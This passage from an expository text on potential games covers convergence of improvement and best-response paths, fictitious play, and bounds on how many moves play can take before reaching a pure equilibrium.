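Conversely, if every improvement path in a finite game is finite, the game has a generalised ordinal potential. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) constructs one by assigning to each profile the number of profiles from which an improvement path leads to it. Suppose a player gains by moving from profile $s$ to profile $t$. Any improvement path that reaches $s$ can continue to $t$, so every profile counted for $s$ is also counted for $t$. The profile $s$ itself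 is counted for $t$ but not for $s$, because players could repeat an improvement path from $s$ back to $s$ forever. The count therefore rises by at least 1 with every improving move.

*Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a different construction, in which the value of a profile is minus the length of the longest improvement path that starts there. Every equilibrium has value 0 and every other profile has a negative value, so all the equilibria are global maximisers. In the stag hunt, this potential is 0 at both equilibria and −1 at the other two profiles, whereas the exact potential is higher at "both hare" than at "both stag". Neither construction helps find an equilibrium in a large game, because calculating the values means tracing moves through a huge number of profiles.

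The earlier two-by-two game with ties shows why the theorem needs the weakest kind of potential, the generalised ordinal potential. From top-left, the players can make three improving moves (down, right and up), and then play stops at top-right. No improvement path is longer, so the game has the finite improvement property even though it has no ordinal potential. Milchtaich's count gives the four outcomes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same values as the game's generalised ordinal potential.

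This gap arises only when a player is indifferent between two of their own strategies. Without such ties, every move leaves the player who makes it better or worse off. A generalised ordinal potential then rises with every gain and falls with every loss, so it is an ordinal potential.

### Simultaneous moves

The proof requires players to move one at a time. The two drivers on the narrow lane each get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If they start on opposite sides and both switch at once, they are on opposite sides again. Each would have gained 1 if the other had stayed put. The potential is 0 before and after, and they can keep switching forever.

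Simultaneous responses can also cycle in larger models. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) describes players on a network who propose frequencies to one another. Their proposals always converge when players make best responses one at a time, but can return to their starting values after two rounds when everyone responds at once.

*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies games in which the potential's value at each profile is drawn independently at random and all players make best responses simultaneously. It proves that when two players have sufficiently many strategies, play almost always falls into a cycle of length two. With a probability of at least 99%, this takes no more than 20 rounds.

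Two-player simultaneous play consists of two interleaved sequences of one-at-a-time moves. Player 1's choice in round 1 responds to player 2's choice in round 0, player 2's choice in round 2 responds to that, and so on. The remaining choices form the other sequence. The moves in each sequence raise the potential until the sequence stops at an equilibrium. If both sequences stop at the same equilibrium, play settles there. Otherwise the players alternate between two profiles, each combining player 1's strategy from one equilibrium with player 2's strategy from the other. A random potential game with 50 strategies per player has about 25 pure equilibria on average, so the two sequences are unlikely to end at the same one.

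With three or more players, each choice responds to several others and play no longer splits in this way. In simulations with three players and 50 or 100 strategies each, and with four players and 50 strategies each, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that play reached an equilibrium with high probability. The same was true when the players' payoffs were highly correlated but not identical. There is no proof yet, and a proof could not cover every game, because the two drivers can still swap sides forever if a third player whose choice affects nobody joins them.

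A little randomness solves the drivers' problem. If each driver who wants to switch does so at random with probability 1/2, there is a 50% chance in each round that exactly one of them switches. They are then on the same side and stay there. On average this takes two rounds.

### Moves between equally good strategies

An improving move must strictly raise the mover's payoff. Suppose that in the two-by-two game with ties, player 2 also switches when indifferent. At top-right, player 2 can move left without changing their payoff. This returns play to top-left, where the same three gains begin again, so play passes through the equilibrium repeatedly without staying there.

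An ordinal potential rules out loops of this sort. It stays the same when the mover is indifferent and rises when the mover gains, so a loop without losses can't contain any gains, because the potential must return to its starting value. Loops made up entirely of ties are still possible, even with an exact potential. For instance, a player with two identical strategies can alternate between them forever. As Milchtaich notes, if players may move between equally good best replies, play stops only at a strict equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others.

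### Infinite strategy sets

When a player can choose any number in an interval, an improvement path need not end. Suppose a single player names a number from 0 to 1 and receives that amount. The player can move from 1/4 to 3/8, 7/16, 15/32 and so on, improving each time but never reaching 1/2, while the equilibrium is at 1.

In this example a player who always makes a best response jumps straight to 1. But best responses can also go on forever. Let two players choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, and let both receive

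$$u(x, y) = xy - x^2 - y^2.$$

Each player's best reply is half the other player's number. From $(1, 1)$, player 1 moves to 1/2, player 2 to 1/4, player 1 to 1/8, and so on. The choices approach the equilibrium $(0, 0)$ without reaching it.

Monderer and Shapley avoid this problem by counting only moves that gain the player more than some fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$. If an exact potential game has bounded payoffs, its potential is bounded too, because the difference in potential between any two profiles is a sum of at most $n$ payoff changes, where $n$ is the number of players. If the highest and lowest values of the potential differ by $R$, players can make fewer than $R/\varepsilon$ such moves. Play then stops at an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, a profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone.

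In the example, the shared payoff ranges from −1 to 0, so at most 99 moves can each gain more than $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Starting from $(1,1)$, best responses stop after four moves, which gain 0.25, 0.56, 0.14 and 0.035. A fifth would gain less than 0.01. This bound does not apply to ordinal potentials, which may rise by smaller and smaller amounts even when every move raises the moving player's payoff by more than $\varepsilon$.

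### Games in which only some paths stop

In many games without a potential, players can still reach a pure equilibrium by improving moves, as long as they don't keep choosing moves that lead them around a loop. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one improvement path leads to a pure equilibrium.

Milchtaich's 1996 paper contains a good example. It concerns congestion games in which each player chooses a single resource and the players may disagree about how much crowding costs them. Rosenthal's potential does not apply, because it requires every user of a resource to face the same delay. Suppose three players each choose one of three cafés. Player 1 likes café 3 best and café 2 next, player 2 likes café 1 best and café 3 next, and player 3 likes café 2 best and café 1 next. A player alone in a favourite café gets 4, but only −2 when one other player is there. The second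 choice gives 2 alone and −1 with one other player. The remaining café gives −60, so nobody goes there. (These are Milchtaich's payoffs multiplied by six.)

Each row below starts from the profile that the previous row's move produced. The last row's move leads back to the first profile.

| Cafés of players 1, 2, 3 | Move that continues the loop | Mover's payoff | Move that ends play |
|---|---|---|---|
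| 2, 1, 1 | Player 1 to café 3 | 2 to 4 | Player 2 to café 3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | Player 2 to café 3 | −2 to −1 | Player 3 to café 2 |
| 3, 3, 1 | Player 3 to café 2 | 2 to 4 | Player 1 to café 2 |
| 3, 3, 2 | Player 1 to café 2 | −2 to −1 | Player 2 to café 1 |
| 2, 3, 2 | Player 2 to café 1 | 2 to 4 | Player 3 to café 1 |
| 2, 1, 2 | Player 3 to café 1 | −2 to −1 | Player 1 to café 3 |

Every move in the table is a best response, so the game has no potential of any kind. But in each of the six profiles, a second player could also gain, and that player's best response immediately produces an equilibrium. In one of the two equilibria, everyone is alone in their favourite café, and in the other, everyone is alone in their second choice.

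The outcome therefore depends on the order in which the players move. If they take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, starting from the first row, they follow the loop forever. If the next mover is instead chosen at random from the two players who could gain, play leaves the loop with probability 1/2 at every move, so the probability of still being in it after ten moves is about one in a thousand.

Milchtaich proved that every game of this kind, with $n$ players and $r$ resources, is weakly acyclic. From any profile, some best-response path of at most $r \cdot n(n+1)/2$ moves reaches an equilibrium, so the three cafés need at most 18 moves. Moving in random order therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability one, as long as every player who could gain has at least some fixed positive chance of moving next. Under that condition, play from any profile has at least a fixed positive chance of following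 such a path to its end, so the probability that it never does so over an unlimited number of moves is zero.

A finite game is weakly acyclic if and only if it has what Milchtaich calls a weak potential. This is a function that increases along at least one improving move from every profile that isn't an equilibrium, but not necessarily along all of them. In a weakly acyclic game, one such function is the negative of the number of moves on the shortest improvement path from each profile to an equilibrium. In the café game, it equals −1 at all six profiles in the loop and 0 at the equilibria.

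Kukushkin proved that games in which players act in sequence and see every earlier action are also weakly acyclic. Improving play can still loop in these games, because a strategy is a plan that covers situations that may never arise. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right and player 2 then replies. If player 1 has chosen right, player 2 can improve the reply to right and also switch to a worse planned reply to left without immediately losing anything. Player 1 may then do better by switching to left, after which player 2 improves the reply to left and worsens the planned reply to right. Player 1 may then switch back, and the loop repeats. The loop disappears if players never change their plans for situations that current play does not reach.

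### Better responses and best responses

In a potential game, play stops whether players choose their best responses or just any moves that improve their payoffs. In other games, best responses can lead to an equilibrium while other improving moves cycle, or they can cycle while other improving moves lead to an equilibrium.

In some games, players can loop if they make any improving move, but not if they always make best responses. Another of Milchtaich's examples has two players and three cafés. With payoffs chosen to fit its conditions, player 1 gets 3 alone in café 1, 2 in café 2, 1 in café 3, and 0 when sharing café 1. Player 2 gets 3 alone in café 2, 2 in café 1, 1 in café 3, and 0 when sharing café 2. Player 1 starts in café 3 and player 2 in café 2. Player 1 moves to café 2, player 2 to café 3, player 1 to café 1, player 2 to café 1, player 1 to café 3, and player 2 to café 2, so both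 are back where they began. Each move raises the mover's payoff, but four of the six are not best responses. If player 1 had made a best response at the start by moving to café 1, both players would have had 3 and play would have stopped. Milchtaich proved that with two players, best-response paths in games of this kind are always finite.

In large two-player games with random payoffs, best responses usually fail to reach a pure equilibrium. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, study games with no ties and at least one pure equilibrium. As the number of strategies grows, the share of two-player games that are weakly acyclic tends to 0 if players may make only best responses, and to 1 if they may make any improving move. After the first best response in a two-player game without ties, only the other player can want to move,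 and that player has just one best response. The path is therefore fixed and can't leave a loop once it enters one. Players who can choose among several improving moves may be able to leave the loop. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, calculated that best responses reach a pure equilibrium with probability of about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$ when both players have a large number $m$ of strategies. With 1,000 strategies each, that is about 6%.

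With more than two players, the order of moves matters more. In large random games, Heinrich and colleagues found that best responses in a fixed rotation almost never reach a pure equilibrium, while best responses in random order almost always do if one exists. Johnston and colleagues explain why random order works so well. Among three-player games with many strategies and a pure equilibrium, about 98.7% contain a best-response path from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium, and this share approaches 100% as players are added. Games in which no best-response path can loop, which include all potential games without ties, become vanishingly rare. Play can therefore often reach an equilibrium without a potential, but a potential guarantees that it will do so in any order.

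### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, players respond to the others' past choices rather than only to their current ones. In every round, all players simultaneously choose a best response to how often each opponent has played each strategy, as if each opponent were drawing strategies at random with those frequencies. Monderer and Shapley proved that in finite games with an exact potential, the frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

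Play may never settle even when its frequencies converge, because the equilibrium they converge to may be mixed. If the two drivers start on opposite sides, each responds by switching. Each has then seen the other once on the left and once on the right, so both sides look equally good, and if they break the tie by switching again, the pattern repeats. The frequencies converge to one half each, which is the game's mixed equilibrium, but the drivers are on opposite sides in every round and always get 0. If each driver tossed a coin independently, they would get 1/2 on average. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* credits Fudenberg and Kreps with showing that this notion of convergence does not suit coordination games.

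In Brown's original process the players update in turn, and Berger (2005) showed that this makes convergence easy to prove in ordinal potential games without ties. Suppose a player switches strategy after seeing the opponent's latest choice. The old strategy did better against the opponent's earlier choices, and the new one does better once the latest choice is included, so the new strategy must do better against the latest choice itself. The opponent is still playing that choice, so the switch is an ordinary improving move. The switches therefore form an improvement path, which must end at a pure equilibrium.

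Simultaneous fictitious play can be extremely slow. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) built two-player games in which both players receive the same payoff. The table shows the game with six strategies per player, where an empty cell means a payoff of zero.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C | Column D | Column E | Column F |
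|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 2 | | | | | 3 |
| Row B | | 6 | | | 7 | |
| Row C | | | 10 | 11 | | |
| Row D | | | 9 | | 8 | |
| Row E | | 5 | | | | 4 |
| Row F | 1 | | | | | |

From the bottom-left corner, ten improving moves spiral inwards through the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on to the only pure equilibrium, where the payoff is 11. Fictitious play follows the same spiral but stays at cells for longer and longer. At a cell with payoff 8, the next strategy would earn 9 a round, so it gains only 1 a round on the current strategy. It has to make up the whole total that the current strategy has earned against the opponent's past moves. Even if ties go in favour of switching, the stays last 1, 1, 4, 15, 76 and 455 rounds at the first six cells and about 2.3 million at the tenth. The players first choose the equilibrium after more than 2.5 million rounds. Panageas and colleagues proved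 that when each player has $n$ strategies, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as $4^n((n/2-2)!)^4$.

Fictitious play can be even slower with more players. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) constructs a potential game with $n$ players and two strategies each in which fictitious play needs a number of rounds exponential in $2^n$. Players who improve one at a time would reach an equilibrium of this game in fewer than $2^n$ moves, because it has only $2^n$ profiles and an improvement path never repeats one.

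## How many moves can it take before play stops?

Every sequence of improving moves in a finite potential game ends, but it may be long. The sequence never repeats a strategy profile, so its length is at most the number of profiles minus one, which is $2^n - 1$ for $n$ players with two strategies each.

Some games reach this limit. Let three players each choose 0 or 1, and give all three the same payoff:

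| Profile | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Neighbouring columns differ in one player's choice, so the players can pass through all eight profiles and gain 1 at every move. Adding a fourth player doubles the number of profiles on the path. The first three players make their seven moves, the fourth player switches, which raises the payoff to 8, and the first three then undo their moves in reverse order as the payoff rises to 15.

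The players can take a shorter path, since player 1 can switch directly from 000 to 100 and get 7. Anagnostides and colleagues remove such shortcuts with a path called a snake, on which two profiles are neighbours only if one comes directly after the other. With three players, 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 is a snake. If the common payoff is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 along the snake and 0 everywhere else, only one player can gain at each step, and play from 000 must follow the whole snake. The longest snakes grow in proportion to $2^n$, so the limit from counting profiles is right up to a constant factor, even for games where only one player can gain at each step.

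### The range of the potential

The range of the potential also limits the number of moves, as it did for moves worth more than $\varepsilon$ in games with infinite strategy sets. If the highest and lowest values of an exact potential differ by $R$, and every improving move gains at least $\delta$, a path has at most $R/\delta$ moves. When all payoffs are whole numbers, every improving move gains at least 1, so a path has at most $R$ moves. In the three-player road network, Rosenthal's potential lies between 15 and 33, so no path has more than 18 moves. Counting the 27 profiles gives a weaker limit of 26.

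In a congestion game with $n$ players, $m$ resources and whole-number delays from 0 to $D$, the potential is a sum of at most $nm$ delays, so it lies between 0 and $nmD$. Each improving move lowers the potential by at least 1, so play stops within $nmD$ moves. With thirty players, fifty roads and delays of up to 100 minutes, this limit is 150,000 moves, although the game has about a billion profiles if each player has two routes.

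The limit $nmD$ is not polynomial, because it grows with the size of the delays and not with their number of digits. Adding one binary digit to each of the game's 1,500 delays doubles the limit. With sixty binary digits per delay, it exceeds $10^{21}$, far more than the limit from counting profiles. The argument therefore guarantees fast play only when the delays are small.

The potential has a small range when payoffs are simple counts. In unweighted Max-Cut, each player sits at a node of a graph, chooses one of two sides, and gets 1 for every neighbour on the other side. The number of edges between the two sides is an exact potential. It is never negative, rises by at least 1 with every improving move, and cannot exceed the total number of edges, so play stops within that many moves. If fifty people all dislike one another equally, the graph has 1,225 edges and the group settles into two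 parties within 1,225 moves. In the weighted party game, where some people dislike each other a million times more than others do, the same argument gives a bound millions of times larger. Penna and Viennot (2016), in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, remark that Max-Cut games are hard precisely when the potential can take arbitrarily large values.

Penna and Viennot also bound how long play lasts when players may move at the same time. They study a network in which each player chooses one of two colours and wants to match their neighbours. The potential is the number of edges whose ends have different colours, and an improving move by one player lowers it. In each round, every player who would gain by switching does so with some probability $p$. If nobody has more than $\Delta$ neighbours and $p$ is slightly below $1/\Delta$, neighbours seldom switch together,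 and the potential falls on average in every round until play stops. The expected number of rounds is then polynomial, but it can be exponential if $p$ does not shrink as the number of neighbours grows.

### Two players

In a potential game with two players and $N$ strategies each, best-response play stops after at most $2N$ moves, however large the payoffs are. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) gives the argument. Suppose player 1 switches to strategy $x$ as a best response. Player 1 now has nothing to gain by moving, so the next move, if there is one, is player 2's best response to $x$. That move raises the potential to its highest value among profiles containing $x$. Every later move raises the potential further, so player 1 never switches to $x$ again. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so each player switches to each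 strategy at most once.

The exact maximum is $2N - 1$ moves, which Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) give in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* for games in which both players receive the same payoff. It is one less than $2N$ because the first mover responds to the other player's starting strategy, and by the same argument the other player never returns to it. In the six-by-six spiral game that slows fictitious play, best responses starting from an empty cell in the bottom row take the maximum of $2 \times 6 - 1 = 11$ moves to reach the equilibrium.

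Improving moves that are not best responses can take longer. Suppose the cells of an $N \times N$ table are numbered from 1 to $N^2$, going left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on, and both players' payoffs equal the number of the cell they are in. If they start in cell 1 and always move to the next cell, they make $N^2 - 1$ moves. With 50 strategies each, that is 2,499 moves, compared with at most 99 for best responses. Even the longer path has fewer moves than the table has payoffs, which number $2N^2$, so exponentially long paths can occur only in games with a more concise description.

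The argument does not extend to three players. After player 1 switches to $x$, players 2 and 3 may respond in turn without reaching the highest potential available while player 1 plays $x$, so player 1 may later return to $x$.

### A concise game with an exponentially long path

In the game with payoffs 0 to 7, whether a player gains by switching depends on what all the others are doing. Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, show that improvement paths can be exponentially long with much less interaction. They study local search, which improves a solution by changing one variable at a time. If each variable is a player and the objective is everyone's payoff, each run of local search is an improvement path in an identical-interest game.

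The basic game has five players, $c$, $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$, who each choose to be in or out. Everyone receives the same payoff, which is the sum of a weight for each player who is in and a weight for each of certain pairs if both members are in.

| | $c$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own weight | 11 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight of the pair with $c$ | | −2 | −4 | −4 | −2 |

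In addition, the pair $p_1, p_2$ has weight 2 and the pair $p_3, p_4$ has weight −2. Starting with everyone out, the players can make eleven improving moves, each raising the mover's payoff by 1.

| Move | Player | Who is in afterwards | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p_4$ enters | $p_4$ | 1 |
| 2 | $p_3$ enters | $p_3, p_4$ | 2 |
| 3 | $p_2$ enters | $p_2, p_3, p_4$ | 3 |
| 4 | $c$ enters | $c, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | 4 |
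| 5 | $p_1$ enters | all five | 5 |
| 6 | $c$ leaves | $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | 6 |
| 7 | $p_4$ leaves | $p_1, p_2, p_3$ | 7 |
| 8 | $c$ enters | $c, p_1, p_2, p_3$ | 8 |
| 9 | $p_3$ leaves | $c, p_1, p_2$ | 9 |
| 10 | $p_2$ leaves | $c, p_1$ | 10 |
| 11 | $p_1$ leaves | $c$ | 11 |

Player $c$ enters, leaves and enters again. It enters at move 4, when it contributes $11 - 4 - 4 - 2 = 1$ to the payoff. Once $p_1$ has entered, $c$ contributes $11 - 2 - 4 - 4 - 2 = -1$, so it leaves. Once $p_4$ has left, $c$ contributes $11 - 2 - 4 - 4 = 1$, so it enters again.

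The larger game has $n$ groups of four players, all connected to one player $c$, so it has $4n + 1$ players. Every weight in group $k$ is $11^{k-1}$ times the corresponding weight above, and $c$'s own weight is $11^n$. Players in different groups do not affect one another directly. Let $L_n$ be the length of the path that starts with everyone out and ends with only $c$ in. With no groups, $c$ enters and play stops, so $L_0 = 1$.

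To build the path for $n$ groups, let the outermost group, which has the largest weights, make moves 1 to 3. Player $c$ would now gain $11^n - 10 \times 11^{n-1} = 11^{n-1}$ by entering, which is exactly $c$'s own weight in the game with $n - 1$ groups. The inner groups and $c$ are therefore in the position from which the smaller game starts, and instead of letting $c$ enter at once, they can play that game's entire path of $L_{n-1}$ moves. It ends with $c$ in and the inner groups out, just as if $c$ had made move 4 alone. The outermost group and $c$ then make moves 5 to 7, which put the inner players back at the start of the smaller game. They play its path a second time in place of move 8, and moves 9 to 11 finish. This gives

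$$L_n = 3 + L_{n-1} + 3 + L_{n-1} + 3 = 2L_{n-1} + 9,$$

which has the solution $L_n = 10 \cdot 2^n - 9$. One group gives 11 moves, two groups give 31 and ten groups give 10,231. With 75 groups, the game has 301 players and a description of 751 weights, none longer than eighty digits, and the path has about $4 \times 10^{23}$ moves. A computer making a billion moves a second would need some 12 million years.

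### The order of moves

Play in this game can also stop after one move. If $c$ enters at the start, the payoff rises from 0 to $11^n$. No player can then gain by moving, so play stops at the same equilibrium that the exponential path reaches.

Play can also end quickly when $c$ does not move first. Suppose $c$ waits until none of the other players can gain by moving. In every group, $p_3$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ enter and $p_4$ stays out. Player $c$ then gains only 1 by entering, because the other players' weights reduce $c$'s contribution by $10(1 + 11 + \dots + 11^{n-1}) = 11^n - 1$. After $c$ enters, $p_3$, $p_2$ and $p_1$ leave in turn in each group. The total is $6n + 1$ moves, or 451 for the game with 301 players. The exponential path requires the players in the outermost group to pause at the right moments while the inner groups repeat their moves.

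Cohen and colleagues prove that a short path to equilibrium exists from every starting profile of this game. Their result covers any game with two strategies per player and a common payoff built from single and pair weights, provided that removing one player, the hub, leaves only separate stars (groups in which everyone interacts only with a central player). Here the hub is $c$, and removing it leaves separate pairs. If $n$ is the total number of players, some path of at most $3n - 1$ moves leads to an equilibrium. The other players settle while the hub stands still, the hub moves if it gains, and the process repeats. If a star can settle in more than one way, choosing carefully between them ensures that the hub moves at most twice. Each of the other players moves at most once in each of three rounds, so the total is at most $3(n-1) + 2$.

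For a given starting profile, we can therefore measure three path lengths. The longest path gives the most moves play can take, and the shortest gives the fewest moves possible with a well-chosen order. The steepest path gives the number of moves under one natural rule, in which the player with the largest gain always moves next. Cohen and colleagues compare the three lengths for games with two strategies per player. Each entry below is for the worst game and the worst starting profile with $n$ players.

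| How players affect one another | Longest path | Steepest path | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| In a star | order of $n^2$ | $2(n-1)$ | $n$ |
| In a tree (a network without loops) | $n(n+1)/2$ | order of $n^2$ | $n$ |
| Through one hub whose removal leaves stars | exponential | at least order of $n^2$ | at most $3n - 1$ |
| In a chain of overlapping groups of three | exponential | exponential | open |
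| In a chain of overlapping groups of four | exponential | exponential | exponential |

Even if the player with the largest gain always moves next, play can take exponentially many moves in some of the chain games. For the games in the last row of the table, no order of moves avoids this.

Another theorem in the same paper gives a short path whenever every interaction involves at least one of a few players. Suppose $k$ players form a core and the other $n - k$ players interact only with the core. For a fixed choice by the core, each outside player has a best strategy that does not depend on the other outsiders, so they all settle after at most one move each. A core player then moves if it can gain by doing so, and the outsiders settle again. Each of the core's $2^k$ possible combinations of choices leads to one settled profile, and play cannot visit the same profile twice. The path therefore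 has at most $2^k(n - k + 1) - 1$ moves. With 100 players and a core of five, that is 3,071. The bound does not help with the game with $n$ groups, because a core there would need at least $2n + 1$ of the $4n + 1$ players.

### Trees

Suppose each of $n$ players has two strategies, and a line joins every two players who share a pair weight. If the lines form a tree, no improvement path has more than $n(n+1)/2$ moves, however large the weights are. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) proved that paths in such games are at most polynomially long. For 101 players the limit is 5,151 moves, and Cohen and colleagues describe a star, in which one player is linked to each of the other 100, with a path of about 2,700 moves.

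A slightly weaker limit of $n^2$ follows from tracing each move back to its cause. Suppose player $i$ enters and later leaves. Both moves were improvements when $i$ made them, so some neighbour $j$ must have moved in between and made leaving more attractive. Call $j$'s latest such move the prompt for $i$'s departure. Either this was $j$'s first move, or some neighbour of $j$ prompted it in the same way.

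That neighbour cannot be $i$, because a pair weight affects both players equally. If $i$'s entry had pushed $j$ toward its new choice, then $j$'s new choice would push $i$ to stay in, not to leave. A chain of prompts therefore never returns directly to the player it just left. On a tree, such a chain never meets the same player twice, so it follows the only path between its two end players and stops at some player's first move. One move can prompt at most one move by each neighbour, since a prompt must come after the neighbour's previous move. Each ordered pair of players, one at the start of a chain and one at its end, therefore accounts for at most one move, which gives at most $n^2$ moves in total. In the game with $n$ groups, $c$ forms a triangle with $p_1$ and $p_2$ and another with $p_3$ and $p_4$, so a chain of prompts can return to the same player and this argument fails.

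When the players form a line or a single loop, the range of the potential also gives a polynomial limit, provided one chooses the right potential. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, replace the weights by small whole numbers without changing which moves are improving. Take three players on a line, A, B and C, with these weights:

| | A | B | C | A and B | B and C |
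|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −3 | 600 | 500 | 1,000,000 | −700 |
| Replacement | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

Each pair weight keeps its sign, but its size becomes twice its rank, so 700 becomes 2 and 1,000,000 becomes 4. Each single weight then takes a value that makes the player gain and lose in the same cases as before. For example, B originally gains 600 by entering if both neighbours are out, loses 100 if only C is in, and gains in the two remaining cases. With the new weights, B gains 1 in the first case, loses 1 in the second, and gains 5 or 3 in the others. The original payoff ranges over more than a million, but the new one ranges only from −1 to 4. Each improving move raises the new payoff by at least 1, so no path in either game has more than five moves.

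For $n$ players on a line or loop, this method gives a range of at most $3n^2 + 4n$. It works because each player has at most two neighbours, so only the signs and the order of size of the two pair weights matter. The method does not extend to all trees, since Kaznatcheev and colleagues found trees for which any equivalent whole-number payoff must have an exponentially large range, even though every path is short. The range of the potential is therefore only an upper limit on path length, and the longest path can be far shorter.

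### Games in which every path is long

The quadratic limit on trees depends on players having only two strategies. Kaznatcheev and colleagues showed that with three strategies, some paths can be exponentially long even when the players are arranged on a line. In October 2026, Heimann and colleagues gave a game in which the long path is unavoidable. It has $2n + 1$ players on a line with five strategies each. From the chosen start, there is exactly one improving move at every step until play stops, and each move raises the common payoff by 1. Best responses, random order and the steepest path therefore all produce the same sequence of $2^{n+3} - 7$ moves.

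The players, in order, are $b_0, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \dots, a_n, b_n$. Each $b$ has strategies 0 to 4, and each $a$ has strategies A to E. With $n = 1$ there are three players and nine moves.

| Move | $b_0$ | $a_1$ | $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | A | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | B | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | C | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | C | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | D | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | D | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | E | 3 |
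| 9 | 0 | E | 1 |

When $a_1$ is at B, $b_0$ gains by switching from 0 to 1, and only then can $a_1$ gain by moving to C. When $a_1$ is at D, $b_0$ gains by switching back to 0, and only then can $a_1$ move to E. One forward run of $a_1$ and $b_1$ therefore makes $b_0$ switch to 1 and back to 0 once. A similar run returns $a_1$ to A and $b_1$ to 0, and $b_0$ has to switch to 1 and back again.

With more players, each $a_i$ controls everyone before it on the line in the same way. It waits at B until all of them have completed a forward run and at D until they have completed a backward run. If a run of level $i$ takes $L_i$ moves, then $L_i = 2L_{i-1} + 7$, where the 7 is the number of moves by $a_i$ and $b_i$. Since $L_0 = 1$, a run of the whole line takes $2^{n+3} - 7$ moves, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ with 151 players. Because every move gains exactly 1, the payoffs must cover an exponentially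 large range, and the numbers in the game's tables grow by two decimal digits with each level.

A month later, *Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) showed that two strategies per player are enough if the interactions are slightly richer. It constructs two kinds of games in which every path from some starting profile is exponentially long. In the first, players interact in pairs, and each interacts with at most three others. In the second, interactions involve up to three players at once, and each player takes part in at most two. Reducing any of these numbers makes every path polynomial. When each player interacts with at most two others and has three or four strategies, some paths can be exponentially long, but nobody knows whether a short one always exists.

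A player's private preference for one side can make the difference between short and long paths. In weighted Max-Cut, players care only about which neighbours are on the other side. Heimann and colleagues credit Poljak with proving that every path in such a game has at most on the order of $n^2$ moves if each player has at most three neighbours. Their own three-neighbour construction is, in effect, weighted Max-Cut in which players may also prefer one side regardless of their neighbours. Monien and Tscheuschner showed that with four neighbours, every path can be exponentially long even without such preferences.

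### A slow path to an easy answer

An equilibrium of the five-strategy line game is easy to compute by dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it. The algorithm starts at one end of the line. For each strategy of the second player, it finds the first player's strategy that gives the highest payoff from their interaction, and stores that choice and its payoff. For each strategy of the third player, it finds the second player's strategy that gives the highest sum of the stored payoff and the payoff from the new pair, and stores that choice and the sum. It continues this way to the far end, where it picks the last player's strategy with the highest total and reads the stored choices backwards to get the other players' strategies.

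The calculation finds a profile that maximises the common payoff over all profiles, so that profile is an equilibrium, though not necessarily the one at which the exponential path stops. In the game with 151 players, the calculation checks 25 combinations of strategies for each of the 150 pairs of neighbours, which takes 3,750 sums, while improving moves would need about $3 \times 10^{23}$ steps.

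The game with $n$ groups is just as easy. Once $c$'s choice is fixed, the other players split into $2n$ separate pairs with four combinations each. Trying both choices for $c$ takes $16n$ evaluations, or 1,200 for 301 players. The method works on any network of small treewidth, meaning one that closely resembles a tree. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) points out that local search can still be slow on these networks.

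A long path, even an unavoidable one, therefore shows only that improving moves are slow. Evidence that finding an equilibrium is hard has to cover every algorithm, as a proof of PLS-completeness does. In weighted Max-Cut with at most four neighbours per player, every path from some starting profiles is exponentially long, but it is still unknown whether the problem is PLS-complete.

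## Is there a faster way to compute a pure equilibrium than following the moves?

Dynamic programming finds an equilibrium of the line games quickly because their layout is simple. For potential games in general, we can still hope for a method, perhaps one quite unlike improving play, that always finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Linear programming, which looks for the best point in a region with flat sides, gives some grounds for that hope. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region, improving as it goes, and most versions of it take exponentially many steps on some contrived inputs. The ellipsoid method visits only the final corner and always finishes in polynomial time.

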